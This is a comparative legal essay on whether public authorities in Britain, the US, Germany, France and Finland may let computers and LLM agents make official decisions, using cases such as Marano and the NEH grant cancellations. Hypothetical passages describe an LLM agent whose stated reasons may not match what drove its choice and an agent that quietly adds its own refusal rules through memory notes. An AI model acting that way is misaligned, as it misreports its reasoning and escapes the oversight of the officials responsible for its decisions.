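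The result is a convincing reading of the statute's words. It also goes further than Carltona, where an identifiable official made the decision that could count as the minister's. After Marano, a taxpayer cannot defeat a notice by showing that HMRC has no evidence of such an official.

### The remark about artificial intelligence

Asplin explained what "HMRC" means in paragraph 37 and wrote that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence." She had just noted that HMRC can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers, and that both sides agreed it had no computers that made decisions themselves.

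The remark contradicts an early reading of the section in Tax Journal's *Section 103* (2020), which told practitioners that the Act provided retrospectively for HMRC to use artificial intelligence to carry out its functions. However, the remark does not bind later courts, because the Court of Appeal did not need it to decide against Marano. The parties had not argued about AI, because they agreed that HMRC was not using it to make decisions. In paragraph 18, Asplin also said that the court was not concerned with whether section 103 would allow "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement".

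A tribunal could therefore depart from the remark, but it would probably want a good reason, because all three judges agreed with the judgment and the section's background supports them. The bill's official notes described automating "repetitive, labour intensive administrative tasks". The minister told the committee examining the bill that computers often "give effect" to officers' decisions (TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*). Neither description fits a model that decides whether a taxpayer was careless.

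HMRC's best reply would be that Parliament wrote "anything" and "a computer", and that a language model runs on a computer. It could add that courts often apply old statutes to new technology. The judges in Marano heard a short argument based on that principle but did not rule on it.

The remark also leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined. If the term covers every system that learned from data, HMRC might be unable to rely on section 103 even for a model that only reads handwritten postcodes. A narrower meaning fits the context better, because Asplin had just referred to computers that make decisions themselves. On that meaning, the remark covers an agent that decides on a penalty and sends the notice, but not an LLM that drafts the notice for an officer to consider.

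Even if section 103 did not authorise the agent's notice, the notice could still be lawful if HMRC found authority elsewhere. HMRC might rely on Rogers and Shaw and prove that officers had authorised the notice. That would be easy if the officers had fixed the criteria, but doubtful if they had given the agent only a goal.

A taxpayer may struggle to challenge a notice on the ground that an LLM made the decision, because they would first have to find that out and HMRC need not disclose it in the notice. HMRC needs to prove only that the notice is its own, which its records will usually show.

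### Thomas Elsbury's request for information

In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business advising on tax relief for research and development (R&D), asked HMRC under the Freedom of Information Act how its R&D compliance team used large language models, and what policies and plans it had for them. Clients and advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and em dashes, and some of the letters did not match the facts of the claim. He suspected that officers were giving a chatbot instructions such as "reject with reasons".

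HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it because doing so could harm tax collection, and it upheld this decision after an internal review. While the Information Commissioner was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty helps deter fraud.

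Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and represented himself. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the panel called HMRC's reversal "untenable" and compared it to forcing a genie back into its bottle. The panel found no evidence that an answer would help fraudsters. It also thought secrecy was damaging trust and could discourage honest businesses from claiming relief, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

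The panel found as a fact that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI. This finding deserves caution because the Commissioner did not attend the hearing or contest Elsbury's evidence. People also use em dashes and American spellings, and a letter that misstates the facts may equally come from a hurried officer.

The ruling required HMRC to state whether it held each part of the information, and then either supply it or give reasons for refusing. Some accounts, including *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025), describe the ruling more broadly, as an order to disclose whether HMRC had used AI.

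HMRC answered that the team had not used generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI* reports that advisers disputed this, alleging that individual caseworkers had used AI tools on claims in 2023 without official approval. HMRC's answer may be consistent with its original statement that it held the information, because Elsbury had also asked about policies and future plans, which a department can have without using the technology. But the answer does not establish what individual officers did, since they could have used AI without approval.

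If a caseworker did paste a claim into a chatbot and send out its reply, section 103 would be irrelevant, because an officer sent the letter. The business would have to argue that the officer had not really made the decision. In Lavender, a company that had been refused planning permission successfully argued this about the housing minister. The business would need evidence of what happened in its own case, which a general answer about the team's practice cannot provide.

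HMRC has since expanded its use of AI. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reported in April that the department was preparing to activate AI agents for its staff. In October, HMRC gave the software company Salesforce a 15-year contract that includes AI tools for caseworkers, according to *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026). Such tools don't necessarily make decisions, but the parties in a future case may find it harder than those in Marano did to agree that HMRC has no computers that decide for themselves.

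### American penalties that no supervisor sees

Section 6751(b) of the American Tax Code is meant to involve two people in the decision to impose a penalty. It requires an examiner's immediate supervisor, or a designated higher official, to approve the initial determination of a penalty in writing. Congress added the section in 1998 out of concern that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examiners were threatening penalties to gain leverage in negotiations. Courts have cancelled penalties because the supervisor signed too late or not at all.

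The rule that a supervisor must approve tax penalties does not cover the standard additions to tax for late filing, late payment and underpaid estimated tax, or any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied that last exception to a couple who had claimed a frivolous deduction. IRS software had handled their case and added a penalty for substantially understating their tax, without a supervisor's approval. The court held that approval was not required because the program had calculated the penalty mathematically, with no examiner involved.

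The arithmetic is simple enough for this to seem harmless. For an individual, an understatement is normally substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10 per cent of the correct tax, and the penalty is 20 per cent of the resulting underpayment. Suppose a couple should have reported $15,000 in tax but reported $3,000:

- The understatement is $15,000 − $3,000 = $12,000.
- Ten per cent of the correct tax is $1,500, so $5,000 is the threshold that matters, and the couple are well over it.
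- The penalty is 20 per cent of $12,000, or $2,400.

A supervisor must approve the $2,400 penalty if an examiner opens the file and proposes it, but not if the software proposes it and nobody opens the file. Without an examiner, the IRS therefore no longer risks losing the penalty because the supervisor's signature is missing.

A Treasury regulation issued in December 2024 keeps this distinction. The exception covers a penalty that an IRS program proposes without human involvement. If the taxpayer replies to dispute the penalty or the tax behind it, and an employee considers the reply, the penalty no longer counts as automatically calculated and a supervisor must approve it. A taxpayer who doesn't reply, for example because they have moved or don't understand the letter, may get no human review before the IRS issues a formal notice of deficiency, which gives them a limited time to go to the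 Tax Court.

There is a good case for the exemption. A supervisor who checked the $2,400 could only repeat the multiplication, and doing that for every automated notice would take a great deal of time. Congress was also concerned about the use of penalty threats as a bargaining tactic, and software does not bargain with taxpayers. But a correctly calculated penalty may still be wrong, because taxpayers can escape it if they had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith, and the software does not determine whether they did.

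The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS, objects in particular to automated penalties for negligence. Under the tax code, negligence includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the law. IRS software can compare returns with the forms that banks and employers send, and treat repeated omissions as a sign of negligence. The Advocate argues that a computer can detect the omissions but cannot determine whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply. She has asked Congress to require that an employee decide every negligence penalty and a supervisor approve it.

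The difference can decide whether a taxpayer owes a penalty as well as the tax. Suppose a woman omits $20,000 of interest from her return, taxable at 22 per cent. She has understated her tax by $4,400, which is below the $5,000 threshold for the substantial understatement penalty. The IRS can charge her a 20 per cent penalty, or $880, only on another ground, such as negligence. If she also omitted interest the year before, the software may treat that as a sign of negligence, even if the bank sent both years' forms to an old address and she asked for them twice.

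### Would a language model's finding be "calculated"?

Suppose the IRS gives the woman's file to an LLM agent. The agent reads her letters to the bank, concludes that she should have estimated the interest from her statements, and issues a notice for $880 that no employee has seen. This answers part of the Advocate's objection, because the agent considered her explanation. Whether a supervisor must approve the penalty depends on what "automatically calculated" means.

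The IRS could argue that the exemption plainly applies. The model produces its finding by computation, calculating the 20 per cent is ordinary arithmetic, and no human was involved, which is what matters under the regulation. The court in Walquist also gave weight to the absence of an examiner.

The better view is that the exemption does not apply. In ordinary English, calculating means working out a sum, not judging whether somebody was careless. The agent calculated the $880 only after deciding that the woman had been negligent, and that decision is what a supervisor could usefully check. The word "other" in the exemption supports this reading, since it follows a list of charges that depend mainly on dates and amounts. If computation inside the model were enough to qualify, the IRS could avoid section 6751(b) for any penalty by having software write the reasons that an examiner used to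 write.

This reading also casts some doubt on the older software that infers negligence from repeated omissions. That software at least applies a fixed test that somebody chose, such as missing income in two consecutive years, and a reviewer can verify that the test was met. Walquist did not settle the point, because the penalty there depended on the size of the understatement, not the couple's conduct.

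If the exemption does not cover the agent, the approval rule is hard to apply, because it requires approval from the supervisor of "the individual making such determination" and the agent is not an individual. A court might conclude that nobody has made an initial determination for a supervisor to approve, and that the IRS therefore cannot charge the penalty until an employee considers the file and adopts the finding. The statute also allows a designated higher official to give approval, which would satisfy the rule if the court accepts that such an official can approve a determination no employee made.

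Either way, somebody would have to read the woman's letters to the bank for the approval to serve its purpose. A supervisor who sees only the agent's summary can check whether its reasons are consistent, but not whether the agent left out the woman's second request for the forms.

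## American limits on passing on an agency's power

The American rule on tax penalties specifies who must approve them, but most statutes that give a federal agency a power name only the agency or its head and leave open who else may use it. The main authority on that question is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a ruling about telephone equipment by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Earlier cases conflicted. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, remembers finding them "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk and credits Judge Williams's 2004 opinion with putting them in order.

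### What the agency gave the states

Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996. Newcomers could not easily build a second network, so the established companies had to lease them parts of their existing networks at regulated prices. Congress left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts, and told it to consider whether going without them would impair newcomers' ability to offer a service. Courts rejected the FCC's first two attempts. The second failed partly because the FCC had required leasing in every market, regardless of how much competition already existed.

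The third attempt included switches, the equipment that connects calls. To move a customer to a newcomer's switch, a technician had to disconnect the line from the old switch by hand and rewire it to the new one. The FCC found that this work impaired newcomers across the country, but it also had evidence that the cost varied widely between markets. It therefore let state utility commissions make exceptions. A state had to end the duty to lease switches in any market where the established company had at least three competitors, or where at least two other firms offered their own switches wholesale. If a market met neither condition, the state had to judge whether newcomers could still manage without leased switches.

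The numbers did little to constrain the states, which had almost unlimited freedom to decide what counted as a market. Suppose two competitors serve a city and two others serve its suburbs. If the state treats these as separate markets, neither has three competitors, and the established company must keep leasing its switches unless the state decides that newcomers could manage without them. If the state treats them as one market, there are four competitors and the duty ends. A company that objected could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC might never give one.

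### Subordinates and outsiders

The D.C. Circuit presumes that an agency may subdelegate a power to its subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. An agency that wants to subdelegate to outsiders needs positive evidence that Congress gave permission. The FCC had none, so the court struck down the arrangement. It rejected the FCC's arguments that an agency may pass on a power unless Congress has forbidden it, and that judges should defer to the agency's reading of a statute that is silent on the point.

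The judges were mainly concerned about accountability. An agency is clearly still responsible when a subordinate decides, much as a British minister is under Carltona, but the public may not know whom to blame when an outsider does. Outsiders may also have their own aims, and the judges thought that letting them decide increased the risk of "policy drift", in which the results gradually depart from what the agency and Congress wanted. The judges applied this reasoning even though the state commissions were public bodies with their own authority over telephone companies.

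State regulators asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but the Court declined in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Telecom Assn* (2004), which neither approved nor disapproved the rule. The FCC's argument about deference would be weaker today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

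The FCC also cited cases in which agencies had lawfully relied on outsiders. The judges answered that none of those agencies had given away a decision. They had used outside help in one of three ways:

- An agency may have an outsider gather facts. One agency hired a contractor to inspect residential psychiatric treatment centres, but decided for itself which centres to certify.
- It may ask an outsider for advice, provided that it makes the final decision and does not simply "rubber-stamp" the recommendation.
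- It may make its own permission depend on someone else's decision, if there is a reasonable connection between the two. The superintendent of the Fire Island seashore, for instance, gave vehicle permits only to drivers who already had one from the neighbouring town.

Defining a market and deciding whether newcomers were impaired in it went well beyond fact-finding, which is how the FCC described the states' work. The FCC also could not rely on its power to review the results, because a vague claim to final authority does not make an unlawful subdelegation lawful.

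### Two limits that Congress cannot waive

The limit in *U.S. Telecom* depends on what Congress has authorized, so Congress can lift it by statute. Two other limits come from the Constitution, and Congress cannot lift them. It may not give away its power to make law or let private parties govern. The Supreme Court set out the current law on both limits in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

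The case concerned a charge on telephone companies that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2 per cent of each company's projected revenue. A campaign group, Consumers' Research, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had passed that power to a private company that manages the subsidy fund.

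The justices upheld the scheme by six to three. Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning that it makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. The statute met this test because it required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" sum and described whom the subsidies were for and what services they could cover. The private company's role in estimating the fund's costs and adding up the carriers' revenue forecasts was also acceptable, because the FCC appoints its board, can revise its figures and has the final say.

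The lower court had thought the two delegations were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this because the limits on the two delegations concern different wrongs, so nearly breaking one limit does not make it worse to nearly break the other.

The difference matters when an agency buys software, because the vendor is a private company, not a public body like the state commissions in *U.S. Telecom*. Congress would remove the subdelegation problem if it expressly allowed an agency to let a vendor's product make decisions, but a court could still ask whether the vendor was exercising government power.

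### Measuring instruments or lost expertise

None of these rulings dealt with software. Coglianese and Lehr, whom Casale disputes, think existing doctrine leaves American agencies plenty of room to use it. They compare software to measuring instruments, reasoning that an official with statutory power to close a bridge in dangerous winds can rely on a wind gauge without delegating the decision to the gauge or its manufacturer.

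They also think that machine learning fits well with the constitutional limits. Someone has to define the system's objective mathematically, for example as minimising the number of unsafe factories that inspectors miss. Such an objective is more precise than many principles that courts have accepted as intelligible. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers make rules for their competitors, but an algorithm, unlike those producers, has no competing business to protect.

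The usual justification for Congress giving agencies so much power is that officials know their subject and can adapt to new circumstances. In a 2021 article on the automated administrative state, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued that an agency that automates its decisions loses both advantages, and so undermines the case for its own authority. They cited legal challenges, on matters ranging from travel to disability benefits, in which automated systems had produced bizarre results. They thought agencies should still use technology, but only tools that improve their expertise.

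Calo and Citron's argument is stronger as policy than as a claim about legal authority. An agency gets its power from a statute and keeps that power even if its staff know less than they once did. The argument has more legal force when an agency must give reasons for its decisions. American courts can set aside arbitrary decisions, and officials who do not understand why their software refused a benefit will struggle to defend the refusal.

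The wind-gauge comparison also becomes less convincing as the software takes over more of the official's job of deciding what the readings mean. Wind speed exists independently of the gauge, so anyone can check the reading with another gauge. The official then decides what speed is dangerous.

### A vendor's agent chooses the clinics

A statute might let the head of a federal health agency award grants to the rural clinics "with the greatest need". The agency might then buy an LLM agent from a software company and tell it to fund the 1,000 neediest of 5,000 applicants. The agent would read the applications, choose the clinics and send the award letters.

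The presumption in *U.S. Telecom* covers federal officers and agencies, so the agent is not a subordinate in the sense the court used. The agency can argue that it controls the agent at least as closely as a junior employee, because it can change the agent's instructions or switch it off. But an employee can also explain a decision truthfully to a superior and lose their job over a bad one, whereas an LLM agent's explanation may not match what led to its choice.

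Whether the agent is an instrument depends on how the agency uses it. Suppose officials define need by the number of patients per doctor and the distance to the nearest hospital, and have the agent find those figures in each application. The agent is gathering facts, and staff can check a sample against the documents. If officials tell it only to find the neediest clinics, it has to decide how much a long drive matters compared with a shortage of doctors. Coglianese and Lehr's argument about mathematical objectives does not help in this second case, because nobody has stated one.

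The software company is certainly an outsider, and it may have influenced the awards. For example, it might have given the agent a standing instruction to mark down incomplete applications, which the agency has never seen. The clinics with the fewest staff are probably the most likely to submit incomplete applications, so the instruction would move money away from some of the neediest. The judges feared this kind of policy drift, and it would count as drift even if the company only meant to make the product tidier. The company might also replace the model halfway through the year. If the new model would have chosen 150 different clinics, the agency's policy has changed without a decision by anyone at the agency.

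Congress chose the words "greatest need", the agency repeated them, and the software company and the model's developer supplied much of their practical meaning. The FCC similarly fixed the number of competitors and let the states decide where to count them. It is therefore more useful to ask who made the choices that settle the close cases than what kind of thing the software is. Using the same product could be lawful if the agency wrote its own criteria, but an unlawful subdelegation if it left them to the vendor.

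The agent may favor well-written applications because of patterns in its training data. The rule against outsiders does not fit this tendency, because nobody at either company chose it. A challenger would do better to argue that the statute required the head of the agency to decide who had the greatest need, and that neither the head nor a subordinate did so.

The agency could avoid most of these problems by treating the agent's choices as advice, but an official would then have to be able to disagree with them. *Consumers' Research* gives some support for letting those choices take effect without express approval, because the charge on telephone companies takes effect automatically if the FCC makes no further changes within 14 days. But by then the FCC has already reviewed the private company's projections, and it receives only one set each quarter, whereas an official who lets 1,000 awards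 take effect after 14 days without opening the files has reviewed none of them.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

An American court has ruled on official decisions for which staff used a large language model. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and institutions. The ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the government chose which grants to cancel.

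Under the NEH's statute, its chair awards grants but must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of humanities experts. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the cancellations. DOGE was a unit in the Executive Office of the President, created in 2025 to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government or managed grants before.

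President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff had already rated recent grants for such connections, and Fox looked for more among the grants that staff had marked "N/A". Nobody at DOGE read the grant applications. Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term.

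ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas. Fox copied the answers and explanations into the lists of grants to cancel.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare projects where the explanation showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the cancellation notices from an email account outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

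### Why the cancellations were unlawful

Judge McMahon, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. The second was that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising grant holders for their perceived views and their association with the previous administration. The third was that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects about particular races, religions and other protected groups.

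The ruling that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants did not depend on its use of ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh would have lacked that power even if they had read every application themselves. Congress had put the chair in charge of the grants and given DOGE no role. The president's orders could not give DOGE that power, and they assigned it only an advisory role anyway. The government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was "purely advisory".

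The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions. McMahon relied on the emails to find that DOGE had made them, and called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". She did not need the rule from *U.S. Telecom*, because nobody claimed that McDonald had lawfully passed his power to DOGE. But her reasoning fits the advice exception well. DOGE could have sent McDonald a list, even one that ChatGPT had helped to write, if he had been free to reject it.

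ChatGPT mattered more to the equal protection ruling. Fox had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT would classify projects as DEI without discriminating by race, and hundreds of its explanations relied on a project's being about a particular race, sex or other protected group. McMahon refused to let the government blame the software, holding that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in its official actions. The tribunal in Moffatt had similarly refused to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate entity. Here, though, being responsible for the cancellations did not give the government the power to make them, so they were still invalid.

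The case would have been harder if McDonald had typed the same question into ChatGPT and adopted the answers himself. That would have removed the objection to DOGE's power, but not the objections based on free speech and equal protection. It is unclear whether a court would have found that McDonald had handed his decision over to the software. McMahon remarked that nothing in the statute permitted a process like DOGE's, but she was contrasting it with the expert review that Congress had prescribed, and did not rule on whether a chair may use a language model.

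That contrast gives some support to Calo and Citron. Congress had built expertise into the NEH's procedures, and a one-line question to a chatbot bypassed it. But Fox and Cavanaugh knew little about the humanities with or without ChatGPT, so the case also shows what happens when an agency's experts lose control to other people.

For many grants, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a decision that DOGE would have made anyway. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. It also cancelled grants that it had never marked as DEI.

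The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices and treat them as having no legal effect. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, and the NEH may still end individual grants on lawful grounds. According to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the NEH has begun restoring the grants. The decision does not bind other judges because it comes from a trial court.

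The grant holders learned about ChatGPT only because they sued. The notice quoted in the ruling cited the NEH's changed priorities and did not mention DEI or AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. The details emerged after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and it produced about 3,700 more documents.

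## Germany, France and Finland: laws that restrict automated decisions

Germany, France and Finland try to settle in advance which official acts a computer may produce alone, whereas Judge McMahon ruled on the humanities grants 13 months after the government had cancelled them. Australia's deeming provisions and section 103 of Britain's Finance Act 2020 mainly make a computer's output count as official. The German, French and Finnish laws also limit the kind of decision or software that qualifies.

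Germany, France and Finland all work within EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects for them. A member state can make exceptions by law if the law also protects the people concerned.

### Germany's ban on automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act came into force on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling). It allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is roughly an official act that settles a particular case, such as a permit or a fee notice. The amending act of July 2026 changed several other sections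 but not section 35a (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, 2026).

An official has discretion when the legal conditions are met and the official can still choose the outcome, for instance when the authority "may" revoke a licence. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the conditions are met. An examiner has this latitude when deciding whether an essay deserves a pass, because a court will not mark the essay again. A decision that involves neither is called bound, and its result follows from the facts and the law.

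*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) lists the purposes that the parliamentary report gave for section 35a. One was to confirm that fully automated administrative acts exist in law. Some scholars had doubted this, reasoning much as the majority did in Pintarich that there is no declaration of intent without a person. The best answer is that German law already treats some permits as granted when an authority misses its deadline, and nobody forms an intention then either. Another purpose was to let the legislature, not the authorities, choose which procedures suit automation.

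The ban on automating discretionary decisions limits computers to decisions that they handle easily and that courts can review in full. It also protects people whose cases need individual attention, which matters more in police law than in routine taxation.

But bound decisions can also be hard to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a decision that depends on a "prevailing public interest". Courts can fully review whether such an interest exists, so the authority has no margin of assessment, yet conventional algorithms cannot apply the phrase. Some scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding such decisions, but its legislative history does not support that reading. Conversely, an authority may be able to automate a formally discretionary decision if only one outcome would be lawful in the circumstances.

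An automated act that breaches section 35a is usually unlawful but not void, so it stands unless somebody challenges it. A court may disregard the breach as an error of form. If the decision required discretion, the defect is more serious because nobody exercised that discretion, and the act may be void.

### The German rules for tax and social security

Tax and social security have their own procedural codes, with looser rules. A tax office may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official handles the case if the office's risk-management software flags the return, staff pick it in a random check, or the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the return. The software's criteria are confidential.

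Section 31a of the social security code sets a similar test but, unlike section 35a, doesn't expressly exclude discretion. Under both the general and the social security rules, an authority must also consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. The authority therefore can't ignore an explanation just because its form has no box for one.

Seven German states have copied section 35a for their own authorities. In 2022, Bavaria left out the section's restrictions. Its authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and offer people advice and hearings offline.

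### The French duty to explain

France's Constitutional Council can review a bill before it becomes law. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, it considered a data protection bill that let an administration base an individual decision solely on an algorithm. The bill's challengers argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation. They were especially worried about self-learning algorithms. If software can change its own rules, they argued, the administration cannot know which rules a decision was based on, nobody can publish them in advance, and the power to make regulations has in effect passed to the software.

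The Council upheld the provision but read it narrowly. An algorithm may assess a person's situation, but only under rules and criteria that the data controller, here the administration, has defined beforehand. The Council also relied on three safeguards:

- The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the administration must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
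- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religious beliefs.

The controller must also understand the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to them. The Council concluded from this duty that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on a learning algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the controller's control and validation.

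Administrations can still use machine learning. For example, they could use software to study old parking permits and suggest a better distance limit, which officials would check and adopt, but they could not let the software change the limit by itself and refuse permits using the new limit.

### Finland's processing rules

Finland's Parliament approved general rules on automated decisions on 23 February 2023, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. The rules took effect on 1 May, with an 18-month transition period for systems already in use.

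Section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act defines an automated decision as one that a computer makes "without being reviewed and approved by a natural person". The English wording comes from *Instructions and support*, a public employment service page on Työmarkkinatori. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority drew up from the applicable law and its own prior consideration.

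The accompanying rules impose duties on authorities when they develop, introduce and monitor a system, as Hirvonen (2023) explained while the bill was before Parliament. According to PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, an authority can introduce an automated procedure only as the country's information management act prescribes. Responsibility thus moves from the official who would have signed each decision to the people who write the rules and introduce the system.

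According to *Automated decision-making*, a page from Finland's Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), the person concerned learns that a computer decided the matter and can ask for an administrative review of a refusal. At Finnish Customs, a computer may accept a request for review, but only an official may reject one.

Learning systems fall outside these rules because the bill covered only "rule-based" automation. A system trained on 50,000 old decisions learns its standard from those decisions, including any mistakes the officials made, and nobody at the authority has derived that standard from the law. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

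### A heating allowance under the three laws

Suppose each country pays a €300 heating allowance to households with a monthly income of €1,400 or less. Nina applies, and the computer rejects her application because her file shows an income of €1,460.

All three countries could allow a computer to decide on its own whether Nina gets the allowance. In Germany, the social security code would probably apply, and comparing her income with the limit gives no obvious reason to involve an official. If the allowance fell under section 35a instead, a legal provision would first have to permit automation. The French administration would have to disclose the algorithm and let Nina appeal to a person. The Finnish authority could write the income limit as a processing rule, and Nina could ask for a review.

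If Nina explained on her form that €100 of the income was a one-off payment that does not count, her countable income would be €1,360 and she would qualify. The German duty to consider individual facts would help her, because a program that reads only the income field would miss her explanation.

Now suppose the €1,460 is correct, but the statute also helps households above the limit if a refusal would cause "particular hardship". Nina writes that she spends €240 a month on medicine for her son, which leaves the family €1,220.

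Under section 35a, a computer cannot decide alone if the authority has discretion, as it does when the law says it *may* pay in cases of hardship. If the law says it *must* pay, the authority has no discretion, and a court that can review the finding of hardship in full would probably see no margin of assessment either. The section's wording would then allow an LLM agent to decide, provided that a legal provision permitted it, even though the case requires just as much judgment.

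The social security test seems to protect Nina better, because her letter is a good reason for an official to look at the case. However, an agency might argue that the letter stops being a good reason once a language model can read letters well. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider this kind of provision more adaptable to technical progress. That adaptability also means Nina could lose her right to an official without a vote in Parliament.

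In France, an algorithm could not decide Nina's claim alone, because it would have to process information about the son's medicine, which is health data. If she had written about a rent increase instead, an algorithm could in principle have assessed her hardship, since the Council did not reserve individual assessment for people. But the administration would have had to define the criteria, such as "rent above 45 per cent of income". An instruction to "decide whether this is hardship" would not meet that requirement, because it leaves the model to supply the criterion.

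In Finland, an official has to decide whether Nina faces hardship. Once the official records the answer, the computer may calculate the payment and issue the decision.

### Whether a frozen model revises its own rules

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights (its learned numbers) before release, so the model would not learn anything lasting from Nina's claim. If the administration tests a version in March and uses the same version in June, the model has not revised itself, and on a narrow reading the French ban doesn't apply.

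Even if an LLM agent's weights are fixed, the rest of the system can change. For example, the agent might keep notes between cases, record after 300 claims that applicants without receipts usually exaggerate, and read this note before every later claim. It would then refuse people for a reason that no official has validated, which under the Council's reasoning amounts to revising its own rules. The administration would similarly lose control if a vendor replaced the model without notice. It could prevent both problems by switching off the memory and requiring a fixed model version.

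Even then, the administration would have to explain the refusal. It could show Nina the instruction, her file and the reasons the model wrote, but those reasons may not match what produced the answer. The administration might reply that officials' written reasons can be incomplete too, and that the Council required an explanation of how the processing was applied to her, not of every calculation. That reply is fair if the model applied a precise criterion that she can check against her file. It is much weaker if the instruction mentioned only "hardship", because the standard the model applied would then exist only in its weights, where nobody can read it.

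Freezing the weights makes even less difference in Finland, where the law requires people at the authority to draw up the rules. The authority could argue that its written instruction to the model is a processing rule. That is plausible for the income limit, though a one-line program would apply the limit more reliably. But the instruction leaves the case-by-case consideration of hardship to the model. The Finnish act (Finlex, 2003) also requires authorities to treat people equally, which is hard to reconcile with a system that might grant Nina's claim on one run and refuse it on the next.

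Section 35a requires only "automatic equipment" and does not mention learning, so an LLM would presumably qualify whether it was frozen or kept learning. In practice, German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, whose steps they can trace.

### A clerk who approves every recommendation

An authority might try to avoid these limits by adding a clerk. Suppose the model recommends refusing Nina, and a clerk with 400 files to clear that day approves the recommendation after eight seconds, without opening her letter.

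If a clerk clicks to approve a refusal that software recommended, without reviewing it, Germany's Section 35a arguably does not apply, because it covers only acts issued entirely by automatic equipment. German law places few restrictions on software that merely supports a decision. The Finnish definition is harder to avoid because it treats a decision as automated unless a person has both reviewed and approved it. The French rule depends on what the decision is based on, not on who issued it. If the clerk considered only the recommendation, the algorithm was still the sole basis.

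In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in SCHUFA (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. The bank decides whether to lend, so SCHUFA could argue that it had decided nothing. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 if the score largely determines whether the bank refuses credit. Otherwise, people would lose protection, because the bank usually cannot explain a score it did not calculate.

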